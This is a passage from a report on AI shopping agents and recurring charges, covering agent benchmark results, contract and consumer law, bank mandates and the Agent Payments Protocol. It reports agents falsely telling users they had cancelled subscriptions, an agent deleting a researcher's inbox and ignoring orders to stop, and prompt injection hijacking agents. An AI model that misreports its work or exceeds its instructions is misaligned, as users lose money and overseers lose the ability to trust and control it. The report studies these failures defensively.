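Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, gained little from the safeguard, reaching only 4% with it and 23% after further training in how to use it. Someone who runs a small model on their own computer therefore cannot expect the protection that Terra got.

The click-checking model can be too cautious. With one agent, the weaker of two versions eliminated deception but lowered completed tasks from 43.5% to 35.5%, while the stronger version cut deception to 1.5% and raised completed tasks to 58%. Checking clicks may also miss the designs that cause the most trouble with subscriptions. If a membership is already ticked, the agent only clicks a legitimate "Place order" button.

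A person can also supervise the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) compared agents, people and supervised agents on 16 types of dark pattern. Supervision helped avoid the patterns, but it was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention, so they could miss other things. People overlook most pre-selected options themselves, so showing them the agent's checkout page is unlikely to be enough. Asking "This renews at $17 a month. Do you want that?" would direct their attention to the renewal.

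Agents can ask users such questions without becoming a nuisance. Among the 17 models Liu tested, those that served the user best tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and the best model asked roughly three per hundred tasks. A simple rule-based program got every task right without asking any unnecessary questions, but it relied on a simulated user who always answered correctly. Real users may ignore a question or change their minds.

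Agents consulted the user in only 46% of tasks where saved preferences showed that the user was undecided and wanted to be asked. An instruction to "check with me before subscribing to anything" is therefore useful but unreliable.

### Agents asked to cancel

Liu also tested agents by having a simulated user ask them to cancel a subscription. The seller's pages showed a warning about lost benefits, an offer of a discount or a one-month pause, and then an optional survey before the final confirmation. Nine of the 17 models cancelled every time.

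For the others, a single instruction could make a large difference. When the user had said in advance to refuse offers, discounts and pauses, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts. Three models accounted for almost all of these acceptances, and one of them, the smallest Gemma 4 model, accepted every time. The request to cancel was identical in both versions, so the instruction caused the difference.

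Agents falsely told the user they had cancelled in 184 of the 440 attempts that met these obstacles and ended without a cancellation. These false reports came mostly from weaker agents. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, made 108 of them, while the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models always cancelled.

### What happens after the purchase

Almost all of these tests end at checkout or at the click that triggers the dark pattern, so they don't measure the charges that follow. A $1 warranty and a membership that would run unnoticed for two years each count as one mistake.

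A test that scores only the sign-up can also count a good decision as a failure. For example, an agent might accept a free trial because its principal wants to read one article, then record the renewal date and cancel in time, so the principal pays nothing.

The tests also rarely check whether the principal learned of a renewal. Liu's test comes closest, because it requires an agent to tell the principal what it bought, the price and any extras. Twelve of the 17 models failed this requirement in 5% of bookings or fewer. But the agent does not have to say whether the purchase renews. An agent that chose the reordering offer could meet the requirement by reporting "I bought the filter for $17", and the principal would have no reason to expect another parcel.

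A more informative test would offer the filter at both prices and then simulate six months of deliveries, charges and renewal notices. It would record the total the principal paid and whether the agent had stated the renewal date. Half of the simulated principals should want a filter every month, because an agent that refuses every recurring offer would cost them $3 each time.

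## Whether an agent's acceptance counts as the principal's consent

A principal tells an agent to buy a $40 kettle. At checkout, delivery costs $6, but it is free for customers who start a free one-month trial of the shop's membership, which then costs $15 a month. The agent starts the trial to save the $6. A month later, the shop charges the principal $15.

In most US states the agent's click probably made a contract, even though the principal never saw the offer, because contract formation depends mainly on whose click it was. The shop may still have had no right to take the money, because ROSCA requires the customer's express informed consent to the charge, and this customer did not know the membership existed.

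### Whether a contract exists

The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999) wrote for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*) follows the model almost word for word.

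UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. The shopping agent and the shop's automated checkout both fit this definition. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the drafters' comments, the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. The principal therefore can't escape the contract just by pointing out that they never saw the page.

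Section 14 has different wording for a person who clicks through a seller's site, referring to actions that the person knows, or has reason to know, will complete the transaction. A shopper who had no way of knowing that a button started a membership could rely on that wording, but a principal whose agent pressed the same button could not.

It is less certain that a principal who tells an agent only to buy a kettle is bound by a membership the agent also accepts. If the principal had sent a human assistant, the shop could normally enforce the membership only if the assistant had authority to join or the principal had given the shop reason to think so. UETA's official comments, however, describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user generally responsible for the results. On that view, the agent malfunctioned, and the principal is responsible for the membership even though the agent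 exceeded its instructions.

Comparing an agent to a tool suited the software of 1999, such as a computer that ordered goods when stock ran low. But the drafters expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly. Under section 9, the effect of an electronic signature also depends on the surrounding circumstances, so a court could consider the narrow instruction. The shop would reply that it could not see the instruction and relied on the click.

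### Undoing the agent's mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some electronic errors. Stern and Greenwood (2025) argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that it lets customers reverse a purchase if their own shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also reads the section broadly.

Section 10(2) covers only a mistake that a person makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and the drafters say in a comment that it is limited to human error. The kettle buyer made no error, since the instruction was clear and the agent departed from it. The table applies section 10(2) to four cases in which nobody had a chance to correct the order.

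| What happened | Can the customer undo it under section 10(2)? |
|---|---|
| The customer types 10 kettles instead of 1 on the shop's website | Yes |
| The customer makes the same typing error in a request to the shop's own AI assistant | Probably, if the assistant counts as the shop's agent |
| The customer's own agent misreads a correct instruction | No |
| The shop's AI assistant misreads a correct instruction | No, because the customer made no error |

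A customer with a right to undo the order can do so only if they promptly notify the seller, return what they received and have not benefited from it. Free delivery might count as a benefit. A confirmation page would also remove the right, because it gives the customer a chance to correct the order.

Section 10(1) gets less attention but could help more. It applies only when both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one side doesn't follow it. If the procedure would have caught the error, the side that followed it can undo the transaction, whether a person or a machine was at fault. The definition of such a procedure includes a callback or other acknowledgement, so a shop might agree to ask the principal before starting any recurring charge. If the shop then started a membership without asking, the principal would have a good argument for undoing it.

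That leaves the general law of mistake, under which one party's mistake can undo a contract. As Stern and Greenwood set out the test, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely unjust).

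Their example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel might have reason to know of the mistake if the agent left a note mentioning the Texas conference. The kettle shop received no such note, and many people start trials to get free delivery. The principal's case would be stronger if the shop had received the instruction "no memberships" or had designed the page to trick agents. Even then, few people would go to court over $15 a month.

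### Whether anyone gave informed consent

UETA does not relax the disclosure rules in other laws. Under section 8, if another law requires a seller to display information in a certain way, the seller must still do so online, and the parties can't agree otherwise. The seller must therefore meet ROSCA's standard of clear and conspicuous disclosure even when the customer uses software.

It is hard to say what "conspicuous" means when the reader is an AI agent. An agent that receives the page's underlying text may easily read pale grey print that a person would overlook. The shop has probably met its disclosure duty if the page would have been clear to a person, but it should not escape liability for a page that would have misled a person just because an agent read it instead.

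The principal's consent is harder to establish than the attribution of the agent's click to the principal. To defend the charge, the shop could argue that the principal is treated as knowing what the agent read. Courts often apply that rule to human agents, since otherwise people could avoid learning unwelcome facts by sending someone else. But to attribute the click to the principal, the shop would be relying on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treating the agent as a tool, and a tool has no knowledge that could count as the principal's.

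The shop could instead argue that the principal consented in advance by letting the agent shop. This argument would be good if the instruction had been "join a membership if it costs less than $20 a month", and a signed record would help prove that instruction. An instruction to buy a kettle gives no sign that the principal agreed to monthly payments, let alone knew their price.

ROSCA therefore seems to favour the principal. But a shop often can't tell an agent from a person using the same browser, so if only a human's knowledge counts, even a shop with an exemplary checkout page could break the law without any way of knowing. A court might avoid this result by accepting the agent's consent when the terms were clear. The principal would then have to seek any remedy from the company that supplied the agent.

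### What courts have decided

No court seems to have ruled by December 2026 on whether an agent's acceptance counts as the principal's consent, partly because agents have bought so little. In April 2026, Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as actual purchases. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* reported that an industry panel in June still described liability as unsolved.

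The closest major ruling concerns access to computers. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon's site, and won an injunction in March 2026. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian computer-misuse laws because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, 2026).

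A seller could cite this ruling to argue that the user also accepts whatever the tool accepts. The analogy is weak because someone can enter a website through software without knowing what the software agreed to. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court was deciding a new question on the facts before it, and that question did not include contract consent.

*9th circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's observation that the assistant depends on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. This could help a principal, because if the supplier's servers guide each step, the supplier has more control over a mistaken click than the maker of an ordinary tool would.

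### The two British papers

The same difficulty is easier to see in British law, which regulates the order button. Under rules from 2013, an online seller must show the price and main features directly before the customer orders, and the customer must explicitly acknowledge that ordering means paying. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* points out that these rules make little sense when a customer has told an agent to buy any blue T-shirt between £30 and £40. It suggests that giving the information to the agent might be enough, but calls the law uncertain and untested.

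The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published two papers about AI agents on 9 March 2026. They cover different relationships, and neither settles whether an agent's click counts as the customer's consent.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for instance by answering questions or processing refunds. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should train the agent to obtain any consent the law requires. It should also correct problems quickly and have people check the agent's work. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

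Under this guidance, the kettle shop would be responsible if its own chatbot had signed the customer up. The guidance also matters for companies that supply shopping agents, because their users are customers too. In one of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

The CMA's other paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), discusses the danger that an agent acting for consumers will not be a "faithful servant" and will steer them towards products that earn more for somebody else. Personalisation could make such steering harder to notice. The CMA thinks an agent that steers or misleads people against their economic interests is likely to break the law.

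Faithful agents can also make mistakes, and the CMA warns that these could be costly when an agent changes contracts or spends money. It is also concerned that people who delegate for a long time will defer too readily and become worse at spotting errors. This would lower λ for recurring charges, since the principal would assume the agent was watching them.

The paper describes a hypothetical agent that manages someone's shopping and subscriptions. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, detailed logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. The liability safeguard fits the kettle case exactly, but the CMA does not say who should be liable, or whether a small recurring charge is "high-risk". A $0 trial could easily fall below any threshold based on today's price.

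### Who bears the loss now

Until the law is clearer, the outcome will often depend on the terms of private contracts. In March 2026 the US retailer Target changed its terms for an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model. TechSpot reported that orders by an agent the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised, according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. They can revoke its access at any time, according to a clause reproduced by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas.

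Target told Tech Newsday that its usual returns policy still applies (*Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*). Returns are a reasonable remedy for an unwanted kettle but work less well for a subscription, because a customer can't return months of a service and may not notice the charges. Section 10 of UETA preserves the law of mistake whatever the parties agree, so terms like Target's can't override it. A general clause about authorised orders also wouldn't show that a customer knew the price of a particular membership.

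Banks may not help either. US customers can dispute unauthorised card charges, but KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that several large banks have warned that a charge may stand if the customer authorised an agent that misunderstood them. In Britain, *I'm a consumer rights expert* by the consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether the usual card protections cover purchases made within an AI platform. One of these protections, Section 75, applies only to items costing more than £100, which would exclude most monthly subscriptions.

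The most generous promise comes from American Express, which announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026 and called it the first commitment of its kind in the industry. It would cover the full cost of a purchase that departs from what the cardholder approved, along with other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* attaches several conditions:

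- the agent must be registered with the company,
- it must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated request,
- the cardholder must first try to return the purchase, where possible, and
- the request must be verifiable, so "best" or "really nice" may not qualify.

"One kettle, up to $50, no memberships" would be easy to verify, and the membership would clearly depart from it. But the published terms do not mention recurring charges, so it is unclear whether the guarantee would cover the sixth monthly payment or only the first. The company also said it would offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow. A cardholder would still have to notice the charge before making a claim.

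### Four proposals

Some lawyers think existing law is enough. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) agrees with a Stanford white paper on civil liability that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. A developer or user could not escape liability by saying that the machine acted alone. This argument is persuasive for large losses, where somebody will sue and a court can decide who was at fault. A $15 charge almost never reaches court, so the loss stays with the principal, who designed neither the checkout nor the agent.

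Another proposal puts the burden on merchants. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* advises them to make sure either that a human is agreeing to their terms, for example with a puzzle that software should fail, or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to agree. But blanket permission would satisfy the second option. An agent's supplier could collect it once, when the user installs the app, and the user would learn nothing about the kettle shop's membership.

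Checking for a human at every purchase would avoid that, but it would defeat the purpose of delegating. Shops could also use the check to keep out agents that compare their prices with competitors'. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that platforms with an unlimited right to refuse agents discourage investment in useful ones. The paper proposes protecting access for agents that can prove the user's explicit authorisation, allow the user to revoke it and keep records for auditing. Its simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate the effects in a real market. For subscriptions, it would be enough for the shop to ask the principal to confirm only recurring charges, so a one-off kettle order would go through without interruption.

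A third group would require suppliers of agents to be loyal to the principal. This would matter if the kettle agent's supplier earned a commission on each new membership. Stern and Greenwood note that a supplier acting as a customer's legal agent has fiduciary duties, meaning it must put the customer's interests first. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, has since tried to make contractual loyalty something researchers can test by observing an agent's behaviour.

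The kettle agent may have been loyal. It sought no benefit for its supplier and saved its principal $6, but it gave too little weight to the renewal. A duty of loyalty would not cover that mistake. Making suppliers pay when their agents exceed clear instructions would cover it, and would also give suppliers a reason to build in a confirmation step. Suppliers might respond by having their agents refuse all trials, in which case principals would miss some good offers.

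The fourth proposal relies on regulators. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher set it out in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, July 2026). They want standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Users could take their preferences and history to a competing agent. Every agent would have an "off button", and the rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

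Audited labels could expose steering that no individual user would detect, and auditors and journalists would read them even if most customers did not. They would do little for the kettle buyer, who needed to know about one membership at one shop. Bartholomew and Becher designed the off button for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts, and switching off the agent would not end a membership it had already started. The principal would benefit more from a list of every recurring charge the agent had accepted, with the next payment date and a way to cancel each one.

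## Limits on standing authority to pay, from bank mandates to agent mandates

A principal who tells an agent to spend no more than $40 on a bag of dog food relies on the agent to obey. If the principal's bank or digital wallet is also set to that limit, it will block a $60 charge even if the agent misread the request or the seller raised the price.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and no separate software enforced it.

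A bank can enforce limits only on what it can see, mainly the amount, the payee and the date. It does not know whether the customer still wants the goods. A $40 cap on each payment prevents large errors, but a customer who does not cancel an unwanted $39 dog food order will still be charged every month. Stopping small unwanted payments requires another safeguard, such as a notice, an end date or a cap on the total.

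### Bank and card mandates in three countries

People gave sellers standing authority to collect money long before AI agents existed, and the rules for this differ between countries. In the United States, Regulation E (12 CFR 1005.10) covers preauthorised transfers, which are recurring electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, sets rules for e-mandates, which let sellers charge a card repeatedly. In the United Kingdom, variable recurring payments let a payment company move money from a customer's bank account within limits the customer has approved with the bank.

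| Scheme | Amount cap | Notice before a payment | Expiry | How the payer stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preauthorised transfers | None required | 10 days, if the amount varies | None required | Tell the bank at least three business days ahead |
| Indian card e-mandates | Customer sets a maximum if the amount varies; large payments need extra authentication | At least 24 hours before each payment | Customer sets a validity period | Withdraw the mandate through the card issuer, or opt out of one payment |
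| UK variable recurring payments | Maximum per payment and per period, such as a month | Not one of the standard's built-in limits | Optional end date | Through the bank or the payment company |

The US rule is strongest on stopping payments. Once a customer tells the bank that a seller's authority has ended, the bank must block that seller's later debits and cannot wait for the seller to stop sending them. A customer who can't get through a seller's cancellation process can therefore still stop the charges. The seller may still claim that the contract continues and the customer owes money, so it is safer to cancel with the seller as well as the bank.

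The same rule does little for people who have forgotten a subscription. It requires notice only when the amount varies, and customers can agree to receive notice only when a payment falls outside a set range. A subscription that costs $15 every month triggers no notice. The rule also doesn't cover credit cards, which many subscribers use.

The UK scheme limits losses best when something goes badly wrong. If a customer caps payments at the equivalent of $40 each and $40 a month, a faulty agent that sends ten $40 orders in a day can collect for only one. Without an end date, though, the customer could keep paying $40 a month indefinitely. The UK's competition regulator required nine large banks to support these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. Using them to pay shops is newer and depends on commercial agreements.

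India's scheme combines the most protections. Before a charge, the card issuer tells the customer the seller's name, the amount and the date, and the customer can opt out. The issuer handles both the notice and the opt-out, so neither depends on the seller, which would lose the sale if the customer opted out.

### What happened to wanted payments in India

India's rules also show the risk of having banks stop payments by default. The central bank postponed its deadline of 31 March 2021 by six months because banks and sellers were not ready, and it warned that without the delay customers might miss payments on a large scale. From 1 October 2021, banks had to decline recurring card charges that did not follow the rules.

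Many sellers and banks had not connected their systems by then. Subscriptions and automatic bill payments failed whether or not customers wanted the service, and to keep it, they had to register their cards again or pay by hand. Some sellers gave up on the method, including Apple, which stopped accepting Indian credit and debit cards in its App Store in 2022.

Most of the failures happened because systems were not ready, and customers who read a notice and chose to opt out would not count as harmed. The episode is therefore poor evidence against notices, but it suggests that a limit can do harm when banks apply it to existing payments before sellers can comply. The UK's new subscription rules avoid this risk by covering only new contracts.

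There seems to be no official count of the wanted payments that failed or the unwanted ones that ended. The Reserve Bank of India reported that customers had registered more than 62.5 million mandates under the new rules by June 2022, so many recurring payments resumed or started anew.

The central bank also raised the threshold above which customers must authenticate each payment. It went from 5,000 rupees when the rules took effect to 15,000 in June 2022, and to 100,000 in December 2023 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. Missing an authentication for payments like these can do serious harm, such as ending someone's insurance cover. The higher limit spares customers that risk but lets larger unwanted payments through with only a notice.

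### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, applies similar limits to AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

Its basic unit is the mandate, a signed digital record of what the principal has authorised. The signature makes any later alteration detectable. Each purchase has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as "up to $40 from either of these two shops", and a closed mandate authorises one specific cart at one price.

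A principal who is present can approve the closed mandates directly. For a purchase in the principal's absence, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent turns the principal's request into a proposed set of limits.
2. A separate screen shows the limits to the principal, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. This creates the signed open mandates.
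3. The agent later fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the open ones before the payment goes through.

The approval screen, which the protocol calls a Trusted Surface, must run on ordinary software with no AI model in it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires this because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks an agent that reads it. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. If agents could approve their own limits, a hijacked agent could raise them.

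The company that supplies the agent may also supply the approval screen and hold the key that signs the mandates. The principal then needs no separate app, but the protection is less independent of the supplier. An approval screen run by the bank would guard against a careless or self-interested supplier as well as a hijacked agent.

#### The limits a principal can set

| Limit | What it controls |
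|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Which sellers the agent may buy from |
| Line items | Which products the cart may contain, and how many |
| Amount range | The most, and optionally the least, for one payment |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, from daily to annually or on demand, and optionally how many times |
| Budget | The total across repeated payments |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest dates for a payment |

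An open mandate does not have to include all of these. The sample Payment Mandate in the documentation, which is for a single pair of shoes, limits the amount and the seller and ties the payment to a matching Checkout Mandate. It expires an hour after it was made and has no budget or recurrence limit, which a single purchase doesn't need.

AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. An hour may be enough for the shoes, but six orders of dog food, one a month, need a mandate that lasts about five months after the first order. The principal may have forgotten the mandate by then, so the advice, which protects people well on short tasks, protects them much less when purchases recur.

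Version 0.2 is also unclear about repeat orders. The recurrence limit lets an agent reuse a Payment Mandate every month, but to prevent duplicate purchases, the specification forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Taken literally, that rule would block the second order of dog food. Developers would need to settle which rule applies before they could offer reliable monthly orders.

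#### Who checks what

Every check must run in ordinary code, so no AI model decides whether $43 is close enough to $40. If the checking software encounters a kind of limit it doesn't recognise, it must reject the purchase.

| Who checks | What they compare with the mandate |
|---|---|
| The shop | Its own identity, the products and their quantities |
| The wallet and, where involved, the card network | The payee, amount, budget, recurrence and dates |
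| The shop's payment company | Whether the payment credential belongs to this checkout |

This division protects privacy because the wallet doesn't need data on what the principal is buying. It also makes the shop responsible for catching extras in its own cart. Suppose an agent has a mandate for one kettle at up to $50, and the shop adds a $6 warranty to a $40 kettle. The cart has to match the permitted items exactly, so the shop's software should refuse the sale. If it doesn't, the wallet receives a request for a $46 payment to an approved seller and approves it.

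The principal could still use the mandates in a dispute, but only after noticing the warranty. A digital fingerprint of the cart links the Checkout Mandate to the Payment Mandate, and someone who has both can show that the principal never authorised the warranty.

A free trial is harder to catch because it may add nothing to the price and, if the shop attaches it to the delivery option, may not appear as a separate product. None of the limits in version 0.2 covers later charges that the seller starts, because the recurrence limit applies to the agent's own repeat purchases.

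The protocol gives some indirect protection here. The shop receives a payment credential for one checkout, and its payment company must verify that the credential fits that checkout, so the shop should not be able to reuse it for next month's membership. But a shop that already has the principal's ordinary card on file could charge that card outside the protocol. The principal is safest if the shop holds only the limited credential.

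### What a standing mandate can cost

The most a principal can lose under a mandate is easy to calculate. If *a* is the cap on each order, *n* is the number of orders allowed and *B* is the total budget, the maximum exposure is

min(a × n, B)

With a cap of $40 per order and one order a month for six months, *n* is 6 and the exposure is $240. A total budget of $150 would lower it to $150. If the principal sets no end date, number of orders or budget, the exposure has no ceiling, and the monthly limit only limits the loss to $480 a year.

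| Mandate for orders of up to $40 | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|
| One order | $40 |
| Monthly, six orders | $240 |
| Monthly, six orders, $150 budget | $150 |
| Monthly, no end date, order limit or budget | No ceiling |
| On demand for six months, no order limit or budget | No ceiling |

An end date alone does not limit total spending in the last row, because an agent that can order on demand could place a hundred orders in the first week. Even with monthly orders, an end date can allow one more payment than the principal expects. If the first order is on 1 January and the last permitted date is 1 July, the agent can order seven times and spend $280. A limit of six orders prevents the extra payment.

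Confusion over units can cause a much larger error. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment in cents, although one of its examples uses 100.50, and it doesn't specify whether the budget is in cents or dollars. If a wallet read a budget of 24000 cents as dollars, it would allow $24,000 instead of $240. The principal would not notice the mistake if the approval screen still showed "$240 in total".

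Exposure is a worst case, and an attentive principal would stop the orders sooner. Suppose the principal stops wanting the dog food just before the first order. With the card-replacement study's average λ of 0.18, a six-order limit would lead to 3.2 unwanted payments on average, costing $127. Without a limit, the expected cost would be $182. With the λ of 0.045 from the service whose subscribers were least attentive, the limit would cut the expected cost from $849 to $205, so a limit on the number of orders helps most when the principal is least likely to intervene.

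A shorter mandate would save more but would interrupt the supply of dog food more often. The agent can reduce these interruptions by asking for a new mandate shortly before the old one runs out. The principal then answers one question every six months, and if they ignore it, the agent's authority ends with the old mandate.

#### Counting payments as well as dollars

A cap on the total can let a hijacked agent make several small wrong payments instead of one large correct one. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a finance agent that must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a replacement recipient for each payment but expects to use only one.

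A cap on the total value of replacements has to be at least 12 units, because the payer might need to redirect the largest payment. If the payer does want to redirect it, an attacker who controls the agent could send those 12 units to the old recipient and redirect the three smaller payments, which also add up to 12. All 24 units would then go to the wrong recipients. Limiting the agent to one replacement would reduce the loss to 16 units, because the attacker could redirect only one of the smaller payments.

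In simulations with 16 to 64 payments, the count limit reduced the worst possible loss by 10% to 17% compared with the amount cap. The reduction was under 3% in another set of tests, and it disappears when all the payments are equal. For a monthly order at a fixed price of $40, a limit of six orders is therefore the same as a limit of $240. A count limit matters more when an agent has a general household budget, because without one the agent could spend $240 on dozens of small subscriptions.

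### Ending a mandate early

A principal who switches dog food brands in March needs the old mandate to stop working then, even if it doesn't expire until June. Version 0.2 sets out no procedure for ending a mandate early. It advises the shopping agent's supplier to let users manage active mandates and to notify them of purchases. It treats managing mandates through an outside approval screen, such as a bank's, as out of scope.

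This is a serious weakness because it relies on the agent to stop, when the limits are supposed to restrain that agent. The shop and the wallet check that the signatures are valid and the purchase is within the limits, but they don't check whether the principal has changed their mind. An agent that kept a withdrawn mandate could therefore still use it.

A wallet could fill this gap by keeping its own list of cancelled mandates. Developers may also add an optional field, from the digital format AP2 uses, that records whether a credential is still valid. As long as both measures are optional, a principal cannot count on every wallet to offer either.

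Deleting the agent does not reliably end an open mandate. The mandate works only with the agent's signing key, so destroying the key disables it. But a supplier may keep the key on its servers, where removing an app from a phone would not affect it. Blocking the card would stop the agent's payments, but it would also stop every payment the user still wants to make with that card.

A changed request can also leave two valid mandates in place. If the principal approves a mandate for the new brand while the old mandate remains active, the agent could order both brands and stay within the limits of each. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that a payment can match a signed authorisation exactly without belonging to the payer's current plan. A better approval screen would show existing mandates for similar purchases and prompt the principal to choose whether the new one should replace them.

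The older bank schemes handle revocation better than agent mandates do. To cancel a mandate, a US customer tells the bank, an Indian customer tells the card issuer, and a British customer can use the bank's app. In each case, the organisation that receives the instruction can refuse the next payment.

### What a signature proves

Suppose a principal tells an agent to "get some dog food", meaning one bag, and the agent writes a mandate for monthly purchases. The principal glances at the screen and approves it. The signature is valid and every later payment is within the mandate's limits, but the mandate did not match the request.

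de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, make this distinction about payment protocols in general. Signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain, but they do not show that the cart matched what the person asked for. The evidence can even count against the principal, because a seller or bank can point to limits that the principal formally approved.

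The approval screen could show the original request next to the proposed limits and the most that could be spent, for example, "You asked for some dog food. This allows $40 a month, up to $240." A principal who wanted one bag would be much more likely to notice the mistake there than in a list of permitted sellers and payment dates.

Fixed limits can still catch problems that an agent could not have foreseen from a shop's website. In an automated check of 330 online merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full price from the published pages at only 18. That number is low partly because their software could not read or assess some pages, and it gathered enough evidence to rank just 115 of the merchants. When a shop's pages don't give the full price, an agent may not know whether tax or delivery will push an order over $40, but the wallet can compare the final amount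 with the cap.

Payment companies are still working out how to share this information. Mastercard has developed Verifiable Intent, which ties the principal's identity to signed statements of what they allowed and shows each company only the parts it needs. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as the evidence to accompany AP2's mandates. A FIDO Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing common specifications, using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point.

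EMVCo, the technical body that writes the specifications for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Without that information, a card issuer that sees a $40 charge cannot tell that it is the seventh order under a mandate that allows six.

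### Automatic buying at Amazon and Google

Consumer products available today avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent narrower authority. Customers opt in to Amazon's Auto Buying by ticking a box and setting a target price, while Amazon's Scheduled Actions can fill a cart for them to review. Google's Buy for Me feature tracks a product's price and, once the customer confirms, completes the purchase on the store's website.

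| Feature | Who approves the final order? | What limits the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Auto Buying | Nobody, once the customer has opted in | Target price, one unit, six-month life |
| Amazon Scheduled Actions, filling a cart | The customer, at checkout | No purchase without checkout |
| Google Buy for Me | The customer, when the price falls | One confirmed purchase |

An Auto Buying request is a standing instruction that, unlike a subscription, buys one unit and then ends, so a $40 request exposes the customer to roughly $40. But it can stay open for six months, which is long enough for the customer to forget it. Someone who sets a target price for a heater in November and buys one separately in December could have a second heater ordered for them in April.

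Amazon lets the customer cancel an Auto Buying order within 24 hours, but a customer who misses the notice that day has to deal with a return. If requests expired sooner, some of these orders would never be placed, though customers would also miss some late discounts. Amazon could ask after a month whether the customer still wants the item, which would do very little harm because the purchase is not urgent.

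If a customer ignores the cart that Scheduled Actions has filled, they buy nothing. That is fine for purchases that can wait, such as printer paper. A missed reminder matters more for dog food or medicine, so giving the agent limited authority to buy them may serve the customer better.

Google's feature also requires a decision for each purchase, so it does not show what happens when an agent spends repeatedly without supervision. AP2 distinguishes this kind of checkout from "truly agentic" transactions, which it describes as coming in the near future. Its published sample agents use mock payment companies. They show that the signatures and checks can work together, but not how many unwanted purchases the limits would prevent.

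Neither company seems to have published cancellation, return or complaint rates for purchases made through these features. Cancellation rates for Auto Buying orders would be especially useful if Amazon reported them by the age of the request, because a steady rise from the first month to the sixth would be good evidence for a shorter expiry.

### How agents ask for lasting permission

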